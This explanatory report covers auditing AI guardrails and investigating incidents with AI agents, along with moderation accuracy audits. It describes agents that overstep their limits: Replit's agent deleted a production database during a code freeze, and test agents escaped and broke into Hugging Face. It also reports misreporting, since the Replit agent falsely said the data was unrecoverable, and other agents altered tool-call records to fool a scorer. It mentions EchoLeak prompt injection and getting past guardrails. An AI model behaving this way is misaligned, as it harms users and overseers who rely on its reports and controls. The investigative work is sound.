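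Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so their figures are better evidence about the design than about the product as Anthropic ships it. The design limits what any classifier can find out. For example, the command "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents don't appear in the command. The researchers built an alternative that first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the classifier a report of what changed. When they replaced auto mode's check with this alternative, keeping the same agent and classifier models, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

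The report of effects also reduced false positives. The paper's own classifier blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. The method is limited because a sandbox can't undo anything that has already left it, such as a message to an outside service.

Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Neither figure is an error rate, because neither measures how many blocks were right. The first excludes actions that the approved lists and the sandbox had already handled. The second counts chats, each of which may contain many actions, and omits blocks that the agent worked around without involving the user. Cursor built a test set of 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, and added invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak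 don't give the error rates.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a bad classifier could produce the same figure, and even a good one would interrupt long sessions fairly often. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls and the errors are independent, a session with 200 classified calls has a 55% chance of at least one false denial.

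### Whether people would do better

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own project. The experiment also didn't measure false positives, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

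Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some probably chose manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

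Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode for such work and checks each tool call. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Reserving manual review for high-stakes work may be more effective than approving everything by hand, because attention fades. Testers in the experiment stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since even the early rate was low, a person who takes over from the classifier needs more information than the text of the command.

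## Reconstructing an incident involving an AI agent

The developer's agent deleted four branches from the accounting firm's server. Suppose one of them, tax-2024, contained a colleague's unfinished work, which he finds missing the next morning. The developer, the agent, the check on tool calls and the server's permissions all contributed, and the firm has to work out from the records which of them to change.

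### The procedure

1. Preserve the evidence. The firm copies the logs of the agent, the guardrail and the server, suspends routine deletion, and saves the versions of the model, the classifier and the software around them. It pauses the agent without wiping its machine, and does all this before anyone repairs anything.
2. Fix the scope. The investigators write down the period, the systems and the questions they will cover, and what they will leave out. The period should start well before the harm.
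3. Merge the logs of everyone involved into one timeline.
4. List the competing causes and, for each, the traces it would have left in the records.
5. Test the causes, first against the records and then by repeating the session in an isolated copy of the system.
6. Report what the records establish, what the investigators infer and what nobody knows.

Merging logs takes more than sorting them by time, because computers' clocks differ. In this example, the agent's log records a file upload at 13:58:10, but the server's log records it at 14:00:50. Several other events have the same gap, so the investigators subtract 2 minutes and 40 seconds from every server time.

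| Corrected time | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:12 | Agent | The developer asks for the deletion of the branches listed in cleanup.md |
| 14:05:40 | Guardrail | The classifier blocks the command |
| 14:11:00 | Server | The colleague saves new work to tax-2024 |
| 14:11:25 | Agent | The developer names the four branches and adds that they were all merged in October |
| 14:12:08 | Guardrail | The classifier allows the command |
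| 14:12:11 | Server | The four branches disappear |

The colleague's work had been on the server for 68 seconds when the classifier allowed the deletion. Without the correction, he would seem to have saved it afterwards, at 14:13:40, and the firm might conclude that no check could have found it.

The timeline shows that the developer named the branch, which rules out one suspected cause, that the agent chose it. Her statement about October was true but out of date. To test whether a missing check contributed, the investigators restore a copy of the repository and repeat the deletion with software that looks for unmerged work. If the software stops the command, the missing check was a cause. A similar test may show that the agent's login, which could delete any branch, was also a cause. An incident can have several causes, and the firm can choose the one that is easiest to remove.

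A single rerun proves little when an agent's behaviour varies. Suppose investigators suspect that an agent ignored an instruction because it came early in a long session. They run the session 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the instruction repeated near the end. If the agent breaks the instruction 12 times in the first group and twice in the second, the instruction's position almost certainly mattered, since chance alone would produce such a gap in about one test in a thousand. If the counts are 3 and 0, chance remains a reasonable explanation, because all three violations would fall in the first group about 12% of the time if position made no difference.

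### Where to look for causes

For the fourth step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, provides a checklist that expands the categories of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

| Category | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; learning methods; the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt); scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools | The scaffolding cuts off error messages before the model receives them |
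| Contextual factors | The task; the tools; the information available | The user's request is ambiguous, or the agent's login has more rights than the task needs |
| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; carrying out the action | The agent reads a warning but treats it as irrelevant |

System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so they can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for instance, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Finding such a cause can be difficult even for the developer. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

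The researchers illustrate cognitive errors with a coding agent that has to add online payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription requires repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the handling of failed payments (action). These labels describe visible flaws in behaviour, and the researchers do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. The categories can also overlap. For example, a badly specified training reward is part of the system but also defines the task.

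Different records help identify different causes. User prompts, outside material such as web pages, and information about tools are relevant to contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs are relevant to system factors. The model's written reasoning, its actions and the timestamps can help identify both kinds of factor as well as cognitive errors, which the framework links to hardly any other record. An investigator with perfect documentation but no activity log could probably find out that an agent had too much access, but not why it used that access.

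Some of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so the framework separates what every incident report should contain from what companies should keep and share only if an investigator asks.

| Records | In every report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | The full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
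| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Training methods, safety measures and change logs; in severe cases, access to the system itself |
| Tools | Name and version, what the agent could do and reach with the tool, login requirements, data the tool collects about the user | Each attempted call and its result, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

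The tool's state is easy to neglect because it is often missing from the agent's log. The log may show the command "delete" and the reply "done" but not what was there before. Public documentation changes too, so the framework recommends linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

The researchers applied the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The researchers could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The first failure would call for better separation of trusted and untrusted text, while the second would more likely call for changes to training. Since they had no internal logs, the case shows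 which records are missing but not how well the framework performs with complete ones.

### What the guardrail did

For each harmful action, the investigators should also reach one of four findings about the guardrail.

| Finding | Record that establishes it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| It was never invoked | The action appears in the agent's or target system's log with no matching guardrail decision, and the configuration from that time explains why | Extend the check to this kind of action |
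| It ran and allowed the action | A decision record for that exact call, with the result "allow" | Change the classifier, its rules or the information it receives |
| It blocked the action and someone overrode it | The denial, followed by an approval with a name, time and reason | Give the approver better information, or restrict who can approve |
| It blocked the action and the agent reached the result another way | The denial, a later and different call, and the target's state before and after both | Check the effects of actions as well as the commands |

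In the accounting firm's case, the guardrail blocked the deletion and the developer overrode the block. An investigator who looked only at the last decision record would find that the classifier had allowed the command and might try to retrain the classifier, even though it had relied on an instruction the developer was entitled to give.

A missing decision record can mean that the guardrail never ran or that the record was lost. Numbering decisions in order helps distinguish the two, because a jump from 5,117 to 5,119 points to a lost record. Some software lets an action proceed when the check crashes or takes too long. The log then contains an attempted check without a verdict, which should count as a failure to invoke the guardrail.

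The fourth finding requires the most reading. After a command is denied, the agent may get the same result with a completely different command, so searching for repeats of the blocked one can miss the substitute. It is better to start from the damaged file or account and list everything that changed it after the denial.

### Joining logs from different companies

An agent built by one company may run on a customer's computer and act on a third company's website. Each party sees only part of the session, and matching the parts by time alone fails when a website receives hundreds of similar requests a second.

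For ordinary requests, a shared trace identifier lets an investigator match records from different services. Under Trace Context, a web standard that OpenTelemetry supports, the software that starts a task generates a random 32-character code and attaches it to each request. Every service that receives the request logs the code and passes it on. If an agent books a flight through a travel site, which then calls a payment company, an investigator can search all three logs for the same code. Each step also has its own shorter code and refers to the step before it, so the investigator can see which request caused which.

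An agent identifier lets a website link several tasks to the same agent and, ideally, contact the company responsible for it. Because anyone can copy a plain name, the operator should sign each request with a secret key so that the website can verify who sent it. The website needs only the identifier and a contact, while the operator keeps the record linking the identifier to the customer's name.

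Both identifiers can be lost. If an agent uploads a file and another program opens it an hour later, that program will usually start a new trace unless somebody has stored the original trace's code with the file. Shared logins can also hide which agent acted. Until early July 2026, many agents in OpenAI's research environment shared one credential for an internal software service, so the login alone did not identify which agent had made a request.

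An agent that has left its permitted environment is also unlikely to identify itself. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, attributed an intrusion to an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had caused them.

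The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing their findings. According to OpenAI, its responders discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. Companies can compare credentials without disclosing them by exchanging digests.

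### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's production database, which held its live data. Lemkin posted about the case on X, with screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there.

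| Order of events | Event or statement | Record that could confirm it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lemkin orders a code freeze | His messages, and the input the model received just before the deletion | His screenshots include the order; only the model's input could show whether it was still there |
| 2 | The agent deletes the production data | The command log and the database before and after | Masad confirmed the deletion |
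| 3 | The agent explains that it "panicked" when database queries came back empty | The query results can confirm that they were empty | No log can confirm panic |
| 4 | The agent tells Lemkin that the data cannot be restored | The list of backups and a trial restoration | False |
| 5 | Lemkin tries the restoration himself, and it works | The restored database and its row counts | Disproves the fourth entry |

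The fourth statement could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have started rebuilding his data by hand even though a usable backup existed. Someone in his position should stop the agent, ask the hosting company which backups exist, and try restoring one to a separate copy. An investigator can use the agent's statement only as evidence of what Lemkin was told.

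Masad's reply suggests several causes. The agent was working in development but could alter the production database. This excessive tool access is a contextual factor, and Replit announced that it would separate the two databases automatically. Masad also acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which might explain its false statement about restoration. Lemkin complained that Replit provided no way to enforce a freeze, and the company promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and talk. The freeze therefore seems to have been only a written instruction to the agent. Probably no guardrail was invoked, though only Replit's internal logs could confirm this.

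Those logs could also help explain why the agent ignored the freeze. If the freeze order was lost from the model's input during the long session, Replit would need to fix the software that assembles the input. If the order was still there, the error was in the agent's decision, and Replit could measure how often it recurs by rerunning the session on a copy of the database.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

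In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training gain internet access through an internal service | An internal team observes such activity around this date |
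| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access to the internal service | OpenAI shuts the service down, preserves its storage and resumes cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
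| 17 July | OpenAI learns of Hugging Face's announcement | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A further alert points to the tests | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | The credentials match | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early article in The Decoder, put the delay between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. The later technical report gives a much longer delay of 23 days between the June alert and the match.

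Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June responders had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Besides logs of the agents, the company needed a record of the responders' decision and reasons, and an automatic referral to someone more senior. Better agent logs would not have solved this problem. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause a test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

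OpenAI's product guardrails were switched off because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company also calculates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

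OpenAI also looked for causes in the tests themselves. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed, but the longer time agents spend on such tasks may also explain the pattern, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks while leaving the time limits unchanged.

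### What outside investigators asked for

OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, along with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. The investigators agreed on seven questions with the company:

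- which models were involved
- what instructions they had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how their written reasoning developed
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test had contributed

The agreement limited the scope of METR's report, excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the report cannot settle whether staff should have stopped the test in June.

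OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the break-in worked but give a poor idea of what the other agents were doing. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

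The investigators also estimated how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator with two overlapping sources can use this method, which gives a much better answer than the company's assurance that a log is complete.

The transcripts had start and end times but no time for each action, so METR estimated these times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. METR also could not query the main model, an internal research system, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented METR from testing causes by running the same model again. Approved reruns in a sealed environment would have allowed those tests while keeping the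 model contained.

METR had too much text for people to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and sometimes played down deceptive behaviour in their summaries. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. Using a model from another developer for part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

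In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had altered the records of tool calls. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two organizations may have been describing different logs or counting different attempts, but they disagree on a basic fact about the evidence, which is whether agents altered it. An investigator should compare the agent's record with one that the agent could not reach, such as the log of the server that received the command.

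### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April.

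In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The evidence had been in stored transcripts for up to three months without anyone recognising it, and a 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed the April record.

When the events are rare, the search should err towards flagging too much. In Kirgis and colleagues' example of looking for agents that delete databases, a person can easily dismiss the false alarms, so the method should aim to miss as few real cases as possible.

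Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its partner had left the access open. In the framework's terms, the models had false information and an unintended tool, and the usual guardrails were not running. Anthropic believes that its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it does not report a replay like OpenAI's.

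It also thinks a clearer prompt would probably have kept the models away from the internet. A controlled rerun could test this. Another case suggests that accidental internet access cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

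Anthropic planned an outside review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. Running them would let METR do the causal tests it could not do on OpenAI's main model.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The action logs from Anthropic's three incidents all show attacks on real systems, but the models' written reasoning differs in ways that matter for fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, which is mainly an error of decision-making. Mythos 5 noted that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then made an error of understanding by concluding from weak evidence that it was in a simulation. An internal research model also assumed it was in a simulation for most of its run, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. The incidents occurred in different tests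 with different targets, so they do not establish that newer models behave better.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The Replit agent described its "panic" after the deletion, in reply to an upset user. The internal Claude model reached its conclusion before it stopped, and its next actions were consistent with that conclusion. But a model's written reasoning can leave out whatever actually influenced it, so investigators should treat it as a lead and check it against other records.

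METR's findings suggest that such reasoning can be candid even when an agent is trying to deceive. At least a fifth of the agents in its transcripts expressed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and they often wrote openly that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but says it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. That would fit Baker and colleagues' warning that training pressure can teach a model to hide its plans.

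Outsiders usually get less of this evidence than investigators do. METR's private report contained more than 100 exact excerpts of reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 for commercial reasons, and METR paraphrased others. Readers can follow the published report's argument but cannot check whether each paraphrase is fair.

### Deadlines for reporting

Several laws require a company to report a serious incident long before it can finish a reconstruction.

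| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days in general; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
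| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed, so it will probably have no practical effect until December 2027. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that immediately replaces the model and deletes the old version after an accident could therefore break the law.

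The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice supports this duty. The code's third draft, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, and the final version kept both. Signatories must update the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

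The code's five-day deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, that would be 20 July, so the deadline would be 25 July. METR began its work on OpenAI's premises four days later, on 29 July. It's unclear whether the code covered the incident, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the main model was never intended for release.

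California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The altered records in OpenAI's transcripts might qualify, although the agents' apparent target was an automated scorer.

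A deleted business database would probably trigger none of these duties. A customer like Lemkin has to rely on the contract, privacy law if personal data was lost, and the company's willingness to share its logs.

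## Auditing a guardrail from its records

Appeals and incident reports reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. To estimate how often a guardrail is wrong overall, people have to judge a random sample of its decisions, most of which nobody has disputed.

### The steps

1. Define the error before anyone looks at a case. The definition has to settle the unit (a message, an account or a tool call), the policy version and how much context the reviewers receive. The block of the school administrator's ransomware question looks right to someone who reads only that message and wrong to someone who reads the whole conversation. The whole conversation is the better standard, because the user loses her answer whatever the classifier received.
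2. Draw one random sample from the blocked items and another from the allowed ones, which the company must have recorded for this purpose.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the verdict, the score and any appeal result. Reviewers who received the blocked items as a separate batch would know the verdict on every one.
4. Have two people judge each item separately, and a third settle the disagreements.
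5. Measure how often the first two disagreed. If they often did, the rule may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, and the company should clarify it before blaming the classifier.
6. Compute precision, the share of restrictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real violations that the guardrail caught.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its guardrail catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests.

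| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 15% (900 of 5,895 blocks). The other blocks all hit harmless requests, and there are so many of them because harmless requests outnumber violations 999 to 1. That precision might be tolerable in a first stage that only passes messages to a slower check, but it would be indefensible in a rule that closes accounts.

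Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal the problem. It is 99.5% here, but a guardrail that blocked nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, and catch no violations.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the same effect on real text. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of which human readers had marked as toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic. The Act requires "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the term, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read it as precision and recall. A platform restricts lawful speech when its filter has low precision and leaves people exposed to abuse when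 it has low recall.

### How large a sample the auditor needs

If reviewers find 20 wrongful bans in a random 1,000, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%. Another random 1,000 might have contained 14 or 27 wrongful bans, so the auditor should also give a 95% interval, which here runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many cases.

The sample size an audit needs barely depends on the total number of bans. The usual formula, which *Governance by Evidence* (2025) applies to a blind audit of 1,000 research papers, corrects for the size of the whole collection, but the correction is negligible unless the sample is a large part of that collection. A sample of 1,000 would therefore work for Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. If 20 of the 1,000 proved wrongful, the total number of wrongful bans would probably be between 150,000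 and 350,000. The estimate based on the company's 398,000 appeals ranged from 42,000 to over two million.

Recall is much harder to measure. In the example above, the 994,105 allowed requests include only 100 violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. Finding none doesn't prove that recall is high. If the guardrail had missed 3,000 violations, its recall would be 23% instead of 90%, and a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in 20. To find ten of the 100 missed violations, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 requests.

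Auditors can label fewer items by sampling some groups, such as messages just below the threshold, more heavily than others. Wei and colleagues tested a version called stratified sampling, in which a second classifier sorts the allowed items into groups by how suspicious they look. Reviewers judge a few items from each group, then concentrate on the groups with the most mixed first results. In the best configurations, this reduced labelling by up to half. A poor sorting classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the results, because people still make the final judgements and the auditor weights each group by its true size.

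Concentrating checks on suspicious records can take more checks than spreading them evenly when the mistakes look like correct decisions. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking whether a contractor has trained an AI model as agreed, includes a simulation in which the deviations left no trace in the monitoring data. In that simulation, concentrating on the training steps that looked suspicious took more checks than choosing steps evenly.

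Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless message in 500 as a violation, the allowed requests will seem to contain about 2,100 missed violations instead of 100, and recall will seem to be 30%. Every apparent miss is therefore worth reviewing again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a daily measurement at Pinterest that includes an analysis of how labelling errors affect the result.

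### An outside audit of Bluesky

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) could carry out most of these steps without Bluesky's help, because the social network publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. They took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful in 2025 and another 1,000 drawn at random. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third broke ties.

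The first two agreed on 1,827 of the 2,000 posts, or 91.35%. Some of that agreement was luck, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56% of the posts.

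The reviewers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts. The researchers had sampled about 111 posts from each of nine categories, although pornography accounts for some 70% of the labels in those categories. The reviewers agreed with every pornography label in the sample but only 51% of the "rude" labels, so weighting the categories by their real size raises the precision to about 95%. An audit report has to state which figure it is using, because 83.7% is the average precision across the categories, while 95% estimates the precision across all the labels in them.

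Missing context probably also lowered the figure. The reviewers read replies without seeing the posts being answered, and agreed with 71.5% of the labels on replies, compared with 90.9% on other posts. Some of these apparent false positives may be the reviewers' mistakes.

In the random sample, the reviewers found 27 unsafe posts, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them. That gives a recall of 22%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 41%. Even at the top of that range, Bluesky would have left most of the unsafe posts unlabelled.

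### Two official records that disagree

Trujillo and colleagues audited eight platforms' self-reported data by comparing the 630 million statements of reasons the platforms had sent to the EU's public database for the second half of 2025 with their transparency reports for the same months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) had just imposed a common format on the reports, so software could compare them with the statements.

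The first two columns of figures both count, in millions, the restrictions that the platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms, so the two columns should match. The other columns contain the platforms' own ratings of their automated moderation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | In the database | In its report | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
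| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | None | 20.87 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

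YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many restrictions on users' content as the database does, although the two counts for advertisements are nearly equal. Snapchat has the opposite discrepancy for restrictions that followed reports of illegal content, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its own report.

The records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated, so an auditor searching for such decisions would find none from either platform to sample. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made the decisions almost as soon as the content appeared.

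The researchers suspect that the database entries and the reports come from separate workflows that apply different interpretations of the same rules. X received the lowest possible rating for its database entries but tied for the highest rating for its report. The user numbers that determine which services face the strictest duties can also look wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. They recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of every report before publication.

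Published reports can also change. On 1 April, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's February report, so anyone repeating the comparison needs to note which version they used.

An AI company could run a similar check on itself by comparing the suspensions in its decision records with the notices it sent and the accounts that are actually suspended. A mismatch would show that a sample drawn from one of the records might be incomplete, though not which decisions were wrong.

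### What the reported accuracy conceals

YouTube's automated systems had a recall of 0.0015, meaning they caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content, yet their accuracy was almost 99%. Both can be true if about 1% of the items YouTube tested broke the rules. In a million items, the systems would catch 16 of some 10,800 violations and wrongly restrict about 3 harmless items. A system that did nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. The recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way, for instance by counting a violation as missed by the software if a person removed it.

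The same arithmetic suggests that the other platforms tested very different material. If TikTok calculated its three figures from one set of items, about 96% of those items were violations. That set can't be a random sample of everything on TikTok, so its recall of 0.938 isn't comparable with Facebook's 0.52, which seems to come from a set with less than 1% violations and may be lower because that test was harder.

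Snapchat's reported precision (0.94), recall (0.95) and accuracy (0.84) can't all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used several test sets. The EU's template asks for the method behind each figure, and readers need to know how many items the company tested and how it chose them as much as they need the figure itself.

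In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist, calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". Davy argues that the Digital Services Act mostly collects counts that platforms already published voluntarily. When Meta's removals of nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, successful appeals more than doubled, but outsiders still couldn't calculate what share of the removals was wrong.

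### Languages and groups of users

A guardrail can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for one group. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests overall but 4% of those in Polish. If Polish accounts for 2% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 harmless requests will contain about 20 in Polish, and the guardrail may not have blocked any of them. The auditor has to draw a separate, larger sample for each language.

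EU law requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official language. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country, which can hide the poor accuracy in individual languages that the rule is meant to expose. In Belgium, for example, good results in French could mask poor ones in Dutch.

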